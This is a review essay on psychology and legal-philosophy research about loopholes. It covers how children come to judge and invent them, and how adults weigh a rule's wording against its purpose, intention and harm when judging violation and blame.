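The instructions may have made the youngest children look less capable than they were. The researchers used the word "sneaky" instead of "loophole", which young children might not know. But a child who hides a biscuit, or carries on playing once the parent has left, is also being sneaky. A five-year-old who suggested one of these was sensibly answering a slightly different question, although the three examples should have made this less common.

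Parents said that children started using loopholes at about five and a half, more than two years before children could reliably invent them in the experiment. At home, though, a child needs only one loophole, can wait until they think of a good one, and can copy an older sibling, whereas children in the experiment had to invent a new one for each story while a researcher waited.

Laura Wagner, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that finding loopholes probably takes skills similar to those needed for lying. A liar has to know what the other person knows. Using a loophole is slightly different, because the parent can see exactly what the child has done, but the child can hide whether they understood what the parent meant.

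### Breaking the wording but keeping the purpose

In the studies described so far, children judged characters who followed the wording of a request but defeated its purpose. *Crime but not punishment?* (Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw, 2019) examines the opposite case, in which children break the wording of a rule but respect its purpose. Bregant's *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment* (2018) describes four experiments on this question with 345 children aged four to ten at an American science museum.

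In the first, children heard that nobody could take more than four library books home. The teachers had made the rule because more than four books wouldn't fit in a backpack, and children were losing books or getting them dirty. A boy named Timmy took six, including two for a friend who was ill at home. In one version he had brought an extra-large backpack that could hold them all, and in the other he had not. Children said whether Timmy broke the rule, whether he should have to stay inside at recess, whether what he did was wrong, and whether the teachers would be mad at him.

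Children could accept that Timmy had broken the rule and still think he should go unpunished. Almost every child said he broke it, whichever backpack he had. All 39 children who heard about the ordinary backpack wanted him to miss recess, but only one of the 37 who heard about the large one did.

Children might have excused Timmy because they assumed books in a large backpack would stay clean. In the second experiment, Bregant told all participants that Timmy had slipped near a puddle but the books were fine. Children still judged Timmy much more harshly when he had carried the books without the large backpack.

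The third experiment kept Timmy's act the same and changed the reason for the rule. Some children again heard that the teachers were worried about dirty or lost books. Others heard that the rule was meant to leave enough books for everyone. Bregant thought Timmy respected that purpose because two of his books were for another child. The fourth experiment used a new rule, that Timmy could have dessert only on the weekly dessert night. He ate dessert at a friend's house the next night, either as a second dessert that week or as his only one.

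| Experiment | Version | Said the rule was broken | Wanted a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, different backpacks | Purpose defeated | 100% | 100% |
| | Purpose kept | 92% | 3% |
| Library, different reasons for the rule | Purpose defeated | 100% | 100% |
| | Purpose kept | 94% | 4% |
| Dessert night | Purpose defeated | 94% | 79% |
| | Purpose kept | 64% | 42% |

The dessert results are less dramatic but may be closer to how children judge ordinary rule-breaking. Timmy has a generous motive in all of the library stories, so his motive can't explain why a large backpack makes a difference, but it may explain why almost nobody wanted to punish him when he had one. In the dessert story he just wants dessert, and two in five children wanted him to get in trouble even though he had eaten it only once that week. Some children may have doubted that his parents' rule applied at a friend's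 house, which would explain why fewer thought he had broken it.

The third experiment also has a weakness, because Timmy arguably defeats the teachers' purpose if they want to leave enough books for the other children at the library. Six books are missing from the shelves whoever reads them. Yet only 4 per cent of the children wanted to punish him. The others may have accepted Bregant's reading of the purpose, or they may have thought that a boy helping a sick friend was sharing as the teachers wanted.

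Bregant found that older children were more lenient than younger ones when Timmy kept to the purpose of the rule, and harsher when he defeated it. This pattern was clear in the first two experiments but weaker in the other two, where it fell just short of statistical significance. In the first experiment, nearly all the younger children already opposed a penalty, so older children had little room to be more lenient. The change with age was mostly in how sure children were, which they could show by answering "maybe" or "definitely".

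Most of Bregant's questions were about what should happen to Timmy or whether he had done wrong, so her results are closer to moral judgements than the ratings of trouble are. But she did not test children on loopholes, such as her example of a child who waves their hands in another child's face and says "I'm not touching you", so she could not tell whether children care more about a rule's wording or its purpose.

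She did include such a case in an experiment that asked 161 adults about parking spaces reserved for residents who were pregnant, had small children or had limited mobility. When a resident in early pregnancy used a space without needing it, 43 per cent of participants wanted no fine. When a visitor from another town used one because she had two small children, 36 per cent wanted no fine. Only 5 per cent wanted no fine for a visitor who neither qualified nor needed the space. These adults were more lenient when a driver kept to either the wording or the purpose of the rule, though some may have thought that favouring residents was part of the purpose.

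### Loopholes among autistic children

Using loopholes seems to require theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Many psychologists think that autistic people find this harder on average. If both claims are true, autistic children might use loopholes less often than other children, or start later.

The claim about autism is controversial. LaCroix (2026), in *Autistic people are not mind blind*, argues that the evidence for an inherent inability to understand other minds has always been weak and inconsistent. A reply, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, objects that he ignores converging evidence from many meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies.

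In a master's thesis at MIT, *Comparing Developmental Trajectories of Loophole Behavior in Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, Broski (2024) surveyed the parents of 202 autistic and 431 neurotypical (non-autistic) children. Using loopholes was common in both groups. The autistic children started significantly later, but the groups did not differ significantly in the ages at which they used loopholes most or stopped.

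Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Loophole Behavior*, compared 200 autistic children with 200 others, also through their parents, and found no difference in the tendency to use loopholes or in how it developed. This conflicts with Broski's thesis on whether autistic children start later. Schulz supervised the thesis and also worked on the second study, and the numbers of autistic children are almost identical, so the two may share many families and not be independent evidence. The second study also had fewer than half as many non-autistic children, which would make a modest delay harder to detect.

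Both studies suggest that many autistic children can do the social reasoning that loopholes require. The results could also be explained by some parents mistaking honest misunderstandings for loopholes. But if parents often made this mistake, autistic children should have appeared to start using loopholes earlier than other children, since a child can take words too literally before learning to plan a loophole. Broski found that autistic children appeared to start later.

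The families who volunteered may not be typical either. League School published a notice inviting parents of autistic children to take part in the laboratory's "Loophole Study". The notice gave the example of the child who puts the phone down and keeps watching, and parents who recognised their own child in it may have been more likely to reply. Parents of children who speak or understand little language may have had less to report. We therefore can't tell from the results how common loophole use is among autistic children in general.

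### Separate abilities

Children succeed at these tasks at different ages.

| Task | Age at which children succeed |
|---|---|
| Excusing someone who breaks the wording of a rule but keeps its purpose | 4, the youngest age tested |
| Expecting less trouble for a loophole than for defiance | 5, possibly 4 |
| Expecting more loopholes when goals conflict | Shown for ages 5 to 10 as a group |
| Inventing loopholes reliably | 8 |

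If Scientific American's account is right, four-year-olds treated loopholes like defiance. This suggests that they understood what the parent wanted, since otherwise they should have treated a loophole like compliance, because the character did what the words said. They apparently understood that Avni's mother wanted a tidy room, and did not judge Avni more leniently for clearing the floor by piling her toys on the bed. They seem to miss that the wording gives her some protection, which older children recognise. In the pilot, older children expected about one point less trouble for loopholes than younger children did.

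Four-year-olds can pay attention to wording in other situations. Bregant's youngest participants agreed that Timmy had broken the rule even when they excused him. But "no more than four books" has only one plausible meaning, so they only had to compare six with four. They also heard the teachers' reason for the rule. To appreciate a loophole, a child has to work out the speaker's purpose without help and notice a second meaning that the speaker didn't intend.

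Murthy and colleagues found that several language models of the time could also rate loopholes much better than they could invent them, and suggested that judging and producing loopholes may depend on separate abilities. The ages at which children manage each task fit this idea, but they could also reflect the tasks' difficulty, since choosing one of four faces is easier than making up a story. A stronger test would give the same children both tasks and check whether those who judge loopholes unusually well for their age also invent them unusually well.

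A child who can invent loopholes may not use them at home. In the experiment, the researcher asked for a sneaky idea, and nobody got into trouble for having one. A child with a strict father may think of the empty bathtub loophole but run the water anyway, and his parents would then report in a survey that he has never used a loophole.

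## Whether keeping to the wording counts as keeping the rule

Adults, like the children who excused Timmy, can separate whether someone broke a rule from whether they deserve blame. This explains much of the apparent disagreement among researchers about whether people care more about a rule's wording or its purpose.

Suppose a guest walks past John's "no shoes allowed in the house" sign. One simple hypothesis is that people will say she broke his rule if she wore shoes, however clean they were. Another is that they will say she broke it if she dirtied the floor, whatever she had on her feet. Both hypotheses predict that people will count muddy boots as a violation and clean bare feet as compliance, but they make different predictions about loopholes. If people judge by the wording, they will say that someone who exploits a loophole has kept the rule, and any objection they have must be to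 something other than rule-breaking. They will call it a violation if they judge by the rule's purpose.

### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about this since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated the nature of rules in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart's example was a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. He accepted that people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, but he thought the rule plainly covered an ordinary car, and that nobody had to think about morality to see this. Fuller asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously allowed it. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, a truck on a pedestal doesn't conflict with its purpose. Fuller concluded that we rely on purpose even in the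 easy case of the car, and don't notice because the wording and purpose agree.

Hart's side of this dispute is a form of textualism, the view that a rule's wording determines whether someone broke it. Struchiner and colleagues derived predictions about ordinary people from the two positions. If people think as Hart did, they should find a violation more often when someone breaks the wording harmlessly than when someone keeps to the wording but defeats the rule's purpose. If they think as Fuller did, they should find a violation more often in the second case.

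A survey can't settle what law is, and Hart may not have meant to predict how people would answer one. Schauer, whose reading of the debate Struchiner and colleagues follow, thinks Hart could have been agnostic about how judges and lawyers actually reason. But the predictions do bear on how people use the words "broke the rule", which matters when researchers ask people whether someone broke a rule.

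### The pull of the wording

Struchiner and colleagues began with a restaurant whose owner bans dogs because one ran around barking and bothered the customers. They told 272 volunteers, mostly Brazilian, the rule and the reason for it. Each volunteer then read about four of eight things that a customer might bring in. For each one, the volunteer said whether the customer broke the rule, and rated how clearly the thing was a dog and how much it bothered other customers.

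| Brought into the restaurant | Is a dog (1 to 7) | Bothered customers (1 to 7) | Called it a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7% |

The robot dog bothered customers almost as much as the misbehaving real one, but only about a quarter of participants thought it broke the rule. Nine in ten thought the quiet dog broke it. This favours Hart. But purpose also had some influence, since more people objected to the cat than to the goldfish, though neither is a dog.

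Neither hypothesis explains the responses to the guide dog. Participants rated it about the same as the quiet dog, both on being a dog and on bothering customers, but only half as many called it a violation. They may have assumed that any sensible ban on dogs has an unwritten exception for guide dogs, or been reluctant to accuse a blind customer. Either way, they were considering something besides the rule's wording and stated purpose.

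One rule about dogs is a narrow basis for a general claim, so Struchiner and colleagues next gave 200 volunteers four rules, about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in a classroom. This time the researchers themselves varied whether the person in the story broke the wording, defeated the purpose, did both or did neither. Participants found a violation 62 per cent of the time when the person broke only the wording, but 22 per cent of the time when the person defeated only the purpose, as someone exploiting a loophole does. The odds of a "yes" were more than five times as high when the person broke only the wording.

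Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, found nearly the same numbers with English speakers under time pressure. The 119 participants learned eight rules and their purposes, then judged twelve short cases under each rule, with up to eight seconds per case. They said the rule had been violated in 65 per cent of answers when someone broke only its wording, 26 per cent when someone defeated only its purpose, 95 per cent when someone did both, and 4 per cent when someone did neither.

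A further 124 people judged the same cases but answered the question "Did this person comply with the rule?" When someone had kept to the wording but defeated the purpose, they said in 73 per cent of answers that the person had complied. So the low rate of "violation" answers for these cases mostly reflects a belief that the act followed the rule, rather than a belief that it falls somewhere between following and breaking it.

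They were slower to say so, however. Typical answers to the clear cases in the first group took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 2.7 when only the purpose went wrong and 3.0 when only the wording did. Engelmann and colleagues analysed the delays with a drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to study quick choices between two answers. It works roughly like this:

1. A person starts somewhere between "yes" and "no".
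2. Evidence from the case pushes them towards one answer, with some random wobble along the way.
3. They respond when they reach either answer. A strong push therefore produces fast and consistent responses, and a weak one produces slow responses that vary.

The estimated push towards "violation" was 1.02 when someone broke both the wording and the purpose of a rule, and 0.24 when they broke only the wording. When someone defeated only the purpose, the push was towards "no violation", with a strength of 0.51, less than half the 1.18 for people who had broken neither. Participants therefore seem to have felt the conflict between wording and purpose in both mixed cases, but to have found it easier to acquit someone who kept to the wording than to convict someone who broke it without defeating the purpose.

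### Fifteen countries

Hannikainen and an international team report the largest test of the two hypotheses in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022). The studies had 5,794 participants in total, and the main survey covered 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the stories used. To prevent accidents, a legislature passes a law to punish any driver whose breath test detects a trace of alcohol. One driver has used a mouthwash that contains alcohol, which breaks the wording of the law without threatening its purpose. Another has taken ecstasy, which threatens the law's purpose but doesn't break its wording.

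Participants mostly went by the wording when judging whether an act broke the law, but their judgements of blame showed the opposite pattern. Parece and colleagues summarise that people considered acts like driving on ecstasy blameworthy but within the law, and acts like using the mouthwash blameless but against the law.

The preference for wording varied markedly between countries. Hannikainen traces this to differences in how much people's moral view of an act affects whether they think it broke the rule. People in two countries could agree that the ecstasy driver behaved badly but disagree about whether he violated the alcohol law, because only those in one country treat bad behaviour as a reason to call something a violation. According to Georgetown Law, both wording and purpose affected verdicts regardless of nationality, so the countries differ in degree.

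This limits what we can learn about one country from a survey in another. If three quarters of Americans surveyed consider a loophole to be within the rules, the share elsewhere could be higher or lower, even if people there understand the rule the same way and disapprove of the act just as much.

### Lawyers and coordination

Legal experts relied on wording even more than lay people did. Hannikainen found that they were more inclined to set aside their moral view of the act altogether and judge by the wording. Struchiner and colleagues had reported that the pattern in their own study was the same among volunteers with legal training, who made up about half of those judging the four rules. The two findings are compatible, because legal experts can show the same pattern as lay people but more strongly.

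Law school may teach people to separate what the law says from what they think of the defendant, or people who already think this way may be more likely to become lawyers. Comparing experts with lay people can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a panel of lawyers should say more often than lay people that someone who exploited a loophole broke no rule, but this wouldn't mean they thought better of the person.

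Hannikainen and his team also tested a reason why textualism might develop. In a game where pairs of participants had an incentive to give matching answers but couldn't communicate, they kept more closely to the literal meaning of the rules. Kevin Tobia, one of the researchers, told Georgetown Law that "the text can be an easier way to come to a conclusion" when people with several points of view need to coordinate.

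Suppose two players each win a dollar if they give the same verdict on a harmless breach of a rule's wording, and 62 per cent of people answering alone would call it a violation, as in the study by Struchiner and colleagues. A player who privately disagrees would match a randomly chosen partner 38 per cent of the time by answering honestly and 62 per cent of the time by going with the wording. If players therefore go with the wording, the moderate majority becomes nearly unanimous.

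Hannikainen interprets wording as a focal point, something people can expect each other to settle on when they can't talk. This makes sense for communities whose members disagree about morality, since they can all read the same sentence. However, in my invented game, players would settle on any answer they expected most people to give. If most people privately sided with the rule's purpose, the same incentive would push players towards it. A game could distinguish between the two explanations by using cases where most people, answering alone, go against the wording.

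Courts and police forces have good reason to want consistent verdicts, because citizens need to know in advance what officials will decide. But a player in the game is trying to predict her partner's answer, so her own may differ from the one she would give if they didn't have to agree. Telling survey respondents to answer as they think others would is likely to make them read rules more literally, and so judge loopholes more leniently.

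### The case for purpose

Garcia and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that people hold someone culpable mainly for violating a law's intention, and much less for breaking its wording.

In one speeding experiment, no participants thought a driver going two miles an hour over the limit should get a ticket, but 88 per cent thought a driver going 32 over should. Between the same two speeds, the share who called the driving illegal rose only from 75 to 90 per cent, while the share who thought it violated the intention of the law rose from 40 to 100 per cent.

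Garcia and colleagues used a parking rule to test whether people just tolerate small offences, keeping the size of the offence the same. They showed 61 adults a photograph of a car parked across a painted line. For one group, the car stuck out towards a wall, and for the other, it blocked part of the next space. The university had made the rule to stop drivers from obstructing other vehicles. About nine in ten people in each group called the parking illegal, but 97 per cent wanted a ticket for the car blocking the space, compared with 52 per cent for the car next to the wall.

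These experiments show that a rule's purpose affects punishment. They can't show that purpose matters more than wording, because the driver broke the wording in both versions of each story. If the researchers had kept the purpose constant and varied only the wording, they could only have found an effect of wording. Bregant's library experiments with children have the same limitation.

Garcia and colleagues also asked people in these two studies to imagine themselves as the driver, and people may judge themselves more kindly than they judge others. They checked this with 122 adults, using stories about speeding, unreported income and catching too many fish. Whether the story was about "you" or "someone" made no reliable difference. In both versions, the more people thought the act violated the law's intention, the more likely they were to favour a ticket.

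A correlation like this doesn't show which judgement comes first. In their last study, 40 adults watched a news report about a homeowner in the American state of Georgia who went outside and shot dead a confused elderly man who had been knocking at his door. The sheriff said that the state's "stand-your-ground" self-defence law might cover the shooting. Respondents who thought the homeowner had violated the law's intention more also tended to rate him as more culpable, with a correlation of 0.60. They may have worked out what the law was for and condemned him on that basis, or they may have been appalled by the shooting and concluded that no legislature could have meant to protect it.

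### One act, several verdicts

Garcia and colleagues' most useful experiment for understanding loopholes concerned parking spaces for disabled drivers. It directly compared the two mixed cases under the law that depends on a car's plate, not the driver's health. Half of the 60 participants imagined being disabled and parking a friend's car that had no disabled plate. The other half imagined having the plate without being disabled. The table shows their answers beside those from the two studies that asked about rule violation.

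| Question | Broke only the wording | Defeated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person break the rule? (Struchiner and colleagues) | 62% | 22% |
| Did the person violate the rule? (Engelmann and colleagues) | 65% | 26% |
| Was it illegal? (Garcia and colleagues) | 83% | 23% |
| Did it violate the law's intention? (Garcia and colleagues) | 37% | 80% |
| Should the driver get a ticket? (Garcia and colleagues) | 57% | 33% |

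The last column contains the loophole cell. Three groups of researchers, using different rules and respondents in different countries, found that people called such an act a violation or illegal in 22 to 26 per cent of answers. Garcia and colleagues also asked the same people whether the parking violated the law's intention. With 30 people in each version, 24 said that it did and only 7 said that it was illegal. At least 17 of the 30 must therefore have said both that the parking was legal and that it defeated the law's purpose. These two answers are compatible, and they don't conflict with the results of the other studies.

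The ticket results fit less well with the idea that punishment follows purpose. More people wanted to ticket the disabled driver, who had done what the law was meant to make possible, than the driver who had taken a space from disabled people. The difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance, so it doesn't show that wording matters more to punishment, but it doesn't support the claim that purpose matters more either. Garcia and colleagues emphasise that a third of participants wanted a ticket for a driver who had broken no law. Of those ten people, up to seven may have mistakenly thought the parking was illegal, so as few as three may have wanted a penalty for something they considered legal.

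Asking whether the driver should get a ticket is a poor way to measure blame here, because an officer can issue a ticket only for an offence. Someone who thinks the able-bodied driver behaved disgracefully may still answer "no" because they see no offence. Bregant's question about fines in her own parking study has the same weakness. Researchers need to ask about blame directly to find out whether people blame someone for using a loophole.

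Struchiner and colleagues tested 24 borderline cases with 175 volunteers. Some volunteers judged only whether the person broke the rule, others only whether the person did what the rule's words describe, and the rest only whether the person was blameworthy, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit another. In one case, a fatal accident leads Congress to forbid sending text messages while driving. Felipe then dictates a message to his phone as he drives and causes a serious crash. On scales from 1 to 7, his ratings averaged 5.4 for blame but only 3.1 for breaking the law. Ratings split similarly in a case about a rule against drinking and driving, averaging 6.7 for blame and 3.9 for breaking the rule.

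These results support the explanation that the two literatures disagree because their researchers asked different questions. People can blame someone for an act and still say that it broke no rule. But the answers are related. Across the 24 cases, verdicts on rule-breaking correlated with blame (0.61) about as strongly as with literal wording (0.55). In one case, about a ban on bringing objects to a fair, participants agreed that the person had done what the words prohibited (5.8), but gave the lowest possible score for blame (1.0) and only 1.8 for breaking the rule. Only about ten people answered each question about each case, so the individual scores are rough. If this result replicates, the case would be a good one to use in the coordination game, because people answering alone seem to judge it by the rule's purpose.

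Wording also influences what people think a rule's author wanted. In the three experiments by Garcia and colleagues where a driver broke only the wording, between 37 and 52 per cent of respondents said the driver had violated the law's intention. They said this about a car that obstructed nobody and about a disabled person using a space for disabled people, although the researchers had just told them what each law was for. Some may have thought that lawmakers also want people to obey the law as written. Researchers who ask about an author's purpose should therefore expect some respondents to infer it from the rule's wording.

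### Whether the blame question creates the split

In the borderline cases, blame affected verdicts on rule-breaking as much as wording did, which puzzled Struchiner and colleagues because wording had clearly dominated in their first two studies. One possible reason was that participants in those studies had also answered separate questions about wording and purpose. A person who has already said that Felipe is blameworthy may assume that the question about the rule is about something else, since it would be odd for a researcher to ask the same thing twice.

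They tested this with 364 new volunteers and a set of clear cases. Each volunteer judged either only harmless breaches of a rule's wording or only cases where someone defeated the rule's purpose. Some also answered a question about blame, and some a question about wording.

| Average agreement that the person broke the rule (1 to 7) | Broke only the wording | Defeated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
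| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Blame question asked as well | 4.58 | 3.45 |

People saw no difference between the two kinds of case unless they were also asked about blame, in which case their judgments again depended mainly on the rule's wording. Adding the question about wording did not have this effect.

Struchiner and colleagues conclude that people spontaneously give moral purpose more weight, and become more literal when they have to consider blame separately. But almost all of the change was in the first column. If people had been calling the muddy barefoot guest a rule-breaker only because they had no other way to express disapproval, their agreement that she broke the rule should have fallen when they were also asked about blame, but it hardly changed. The blame question seems to let people admit that a harmless act broke a rule, once they have made clear that they don't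 blame anyone for it.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the later replication. Engelmann and colleagues never asked about blame, and they hurried their participants, which ought to encourage spontaneous answers, yet they still found 65 per cent against 26. This is probably because their participants judged every kind of case under every rule. Someone who sees a guest in clean new sneakers, then a barefoot guest staining the carpet, can hardly miss that following a rule's wording differs from serving its purpose, and may decide that the question is about wording. Someone who sees only barefoot guests with dirty feet has nothing to compare them with. The studies also differed in language and in the form of the answers, so this explanation needs a direct test, in which some participants judge one kind of case and others judge all four.

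Hannikainen's participants assessed blame as well as violation, which may have strengthened the preference for wording in his survey. The replication suggests that the preference doesn't depend on the blame question. Still, asking about blame can make people more likely to say that a harmless breach broke the rule. The blame question seems to matter less for loopholes, where the average rating stayed at about 3.5, just below the middle of the scale, with or without it.

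More recent work has kept the basic finding. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), which compares people with language models, starts from the position that people judge violations by both wording and purpose, and that several other factors strengthen the influence of one or the other. Engelmann and colleagues mention two such factors from earlier research: people pay more attention to a rule's purpose if they consider the lawmaker's goal good, and keep more closely to its wording if they have time to reflect.

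Researchers still disagree about why purpose has any effect. Struchiner and colleagues give two explanations that fit their data equally well. The first is that the ordinary idea of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose. If so, the 22 to 26 per cent who call a loophole a violation are applying the idea correctly and giving purpose more weight than most people do. The second is that the idea may include only the wording, and people sometimes say "she didn't break the rule" when they mean "leave her alone". If so, those who call a loophole a violation are misusing the word to condemn the act.

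### Acts that only look like loopholes

Like John's muddy guest, many of the people in these stories may not be exploiting anything. One of the barefoot guests that Engelmann and colleagues describe stains the carpet by accident, because her toe is bleeding. It would be strange to blame her as one might blame a guest who took off his shoes and then walked through a flower bed to make a point. The driver who takes ecstasy probably isn't relying on the wording of the alcohol law either. The disabled-parking story comes closer to exploitation, but readers aren't told why the driver chose the space.

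Whether a story describes an accident or a deliberate trick matters more for blame than for violation. A verdict based on wording should be the same for the bleeding guest and the spiteful one, since both are barefoot, but blame should differ sharply between them. Averaging blame ratings across stories that mix accidents with deliberate tricks will therefore understate how much people blame the tricks.

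It is also hard to tell what people are blaming in these stories. Struchiner and colleagues point out that defeating a rule's purpose is different from acting wrongly. An ambulance that drives into the park raises the risk of an accident there, which the ban on vehicles was meant to prevent, but few people would condemn the driver. The ecstasy driver, by contrast, is endangering other people, who would have good reason to blame him even if there had never been a law about alcohol.

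## How much intention and harm matter

People may blame the driver on ecstasy because he defeated the purpose of the alcohol law, because they think he meant to exploit its wording, or because he put other people in danger. Many of the stories described so far change more than one of these factors at once, so it is hard to tell which ones affected people's judgments.

Whether someone defeats a rule's purpose, whether they meant to, and how much harm they cause can vary independently. John's muddy guest may defeat his purpose without meaning to, while a spiteful guest may fail to because rain rinses his feet before he reaches the door. The same footprints might take a minute to mop up or ruin a borrowed rug.

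It helps to define harm as an injury or loss that would matter even without a rule. Every loophole frustrates the rule's author, so if frustration counted as harm, every loophole would be harmful by definition and researchers couldn't test harm as a separate cause.

### Belief, desire and consequence

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from a bar in Massachusetts and skid on the snow. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but few people would want to give them the same sentence.

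To find out how people reach such verdicts, Cushman wrote eight stories and varied three facts in each. In one, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either believes the heat will travel down the metal or doesn't. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Separate groups of 160 people answered four questions about the stories on seven-point scales. The table shows how much of the variation in their average answers each fact explained.

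| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The burn hardly affected how wrong people thought Jenny's behaviour was, but it substantially affected blame and punishment. These percentages describe averages of at least ten people's ratings. Averaging smooths out most of the disagreement between individuals, so the three facts would predict one person's answer much less well.

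Cushman explains the pattern with two mental processes. In the first, people start from a harmful outcome and look for whoever caused it. In the second, they start from an action and consider what the person who did it believed and wanted. Judgements of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second process, whereas blame and punishment depend on both.

If the processes compete, a harm with some other cause should distract people from a bad intention. Cushman tested this with a runner called Brown, who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad in the false belief that they will kill him. The rival is fine in one version, but in the other he dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that happened to be in the salad. Brown does the same thing with the same intention in both versions, yet more people wanted to spare him prison when the rival died. In a first sample of 400 people, 34.5 per cent wanted no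 prison for Brown when the rival died, compared with 19.5 per cent when he didn't. In a second sample of 200, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent.

This strange result comes from a single pair of stories. The hazelnut version, as printed in the paper, also says at one point that Brown has the allergy. If participants read the same text, some may have let Brown off because they had lost track of who did what. However, there was a similar pattern in an experiment with all eight original contexts. People blamed Jenny less when her partner let go of the hot metal in time but then got burned picking up another piece than when the partner escaped unhurt.

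Kupfer et al. describe a rival explanation for the effect of outcomes. People who hear about a burned hand may infer that Jenny was careless, and blame her for that state of mind rather than for the harm itself. The research they review partly supports this, but bad outcomes still lead to harsher punishment after allowing for perceived carelessness, so harm seems to have its own effect, at least on punishment.

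The two-process account has trouble explaining why people would judge a loophole more leniently than open defiance. The girl who sets the tablet on the table and a girl who keeps it in her hands both know that their father wants them to stop watching, and both carry on. If he can tell what the first girl is doing, her beliefs, desires and results are the same as the defiant girl's, so neither process gives him a reason to be more lenient with her. Any leniency has to come from doubt about what she believed, or from something outside the account, such as amusement or respect for the wording.

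People probably also give loophole exploiters little credit for bearing no ill will. Someone who uses a loophole usually wants to finish a film or save some money, and doesn't want to upset whoever made the rule, but knows that using the loophole will upset them. On all four of Cushman's questions, what the person believed would happen explained people's judgments better than what the person wanted. But his stories were about burns, broken ankles and poison, so the finding may not apply when someone knows they will annoy their father rather than injure someone.

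### Loopholes in moral stories

Parece and colleagues suspected that exploiting a loophole would earn no leniency if the act was morally wrong, and might even lead people to judge it more harshly. They imagine a man who discovers his wife's affair and tells her, "I want you to stop seeing Bill." She leaves Bill and starts an affair with Ted. The researchers think this seems more outrageous than a plain refusal, because she is treating fidelity as a joke.

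To test this, they wrote twelve moral stories to compare with the everyday ones, and another 180 adults rated them on the same three scales. The stories covered five kinds of moral concern from Moral Foundations Theory: harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation. In one story, Finn takes a package from his neighbour's porch and a friend says, "Put that package back." Finn either puts it back and walks on, takes it home, or puts it back and takes a different one.

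| Average rating of a loophole (scale 0 to 10) | Everyday stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble, compared with defiance | 1.14 lower | 0.25 lower |
| Upset, compared with defiance | 1.28 lower | 0.30 lower |
| Funniness, compared with defiance | 1.13 higher | 0.15 higher |
| Trouble, compared with compliance | 4.30 higher | 5.06 higher |
| Upset, compared with compliance | 4.76 higher | 5.03 higher |
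| Funniness, compared with compliance | 1.11 higher | 0.13 lower |

People expected both loopholes and defiance to cause more trouble than compliance. In the moral stories, the increase for loopholes was about 95 per cent of the increase for defiance, compared with 79 per cent in the everyday stories. The gap in trouble between loopholes and defiance was 0.89 points smaller in the moral stories (standard error 0.26), so the difference between the two sets of stories is unlikely to be due to chance.

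Parece and colleagues conclude that loopholes in a moral context are as bad as defiance, but their data are also compatible with loopholes being judged slightly less harshly. The gap of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.18, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. A gap of 0.6 would still be about half the gap in everyday contexts.

In the second study, 150 adults chose which response would bring more trouble, and their choices suggest that loopholes keep some advantage over defiance even when the act is a moral wrong. Participants picked the loophole about 15 per cent of the time in the everyday stories and 32 per cent in the moral ones (regression coefficients of −1.700 and −0.748, in log odds), so they still picked defiance about 68 per cent of the time in the moral stories.

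The analysis seems to treat each person's twelve choices as independent, which exaggerates its precision. But defiance would still be clearly ahead if the standard error were three times as large. The two studies also agree more than they appear to, because a forced choice can reveal differences too small to show up on a scale.

Parece and colleagues were surprised that people did not rate loopholes worse than defiance overall. People may still do so in particular stories. The average of 32 per cent could arise if those who judged the loophole worse were spread evenly across the moral stories, or if most people judged the loophole worse in three or four stories and the defiance worse in the rest. The story about the affair with Ted would be a good candidate, because the loophole there adds mockery to the original wrong.

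Parece and colleagues' revised preprint keeps both studies and the same numbers of participants. It changes the subtitle from "Moral Violations Make Intentional Misunderstandings Worse" to "Moral Contexts Increase the Cost of Intentional Misunderstandings", and describes the moral cases as attempts to dodge an obligation. Moral context again affected judgments of loopholes and defiance differently in the added experiment, which measured blame, permissibility and offence, which they call "indirect costs".

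Asking about both blame and permissibility could help show whether harm causes the effect. On Cushman's account, consequences influence blame much more than permissibility. So if harm removes the leniency, the moral stories should affect blame more. If they affect both about equally, people are probably reacting to what the exploiter knew or wanted.

### What else changes in the moral stories

People may tolerate loopholes less when the harm is greater, but Parece and colleagues write that this explanation "remains to be examined". Their moral stories also differ from the everyday ones in several ways besides the degree of harm.

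The coefficients imply that expected trouble was higher in the moral stories than in the everyday ones, by about 1.3 points for compliance, 1.1 points for defiance and 2.0 points for loopholes. Even compliance may bring more trouble in a moral story because the person has already done something wrong. Finn has already stolen the package when his friend speaks, and putting it back doesn't undo that, whereas Omar has done nothing wrong when his housemate objects to the basketball. In a story like Finn's, the loophole is therefore a second offence by someone the speaker has just caught.

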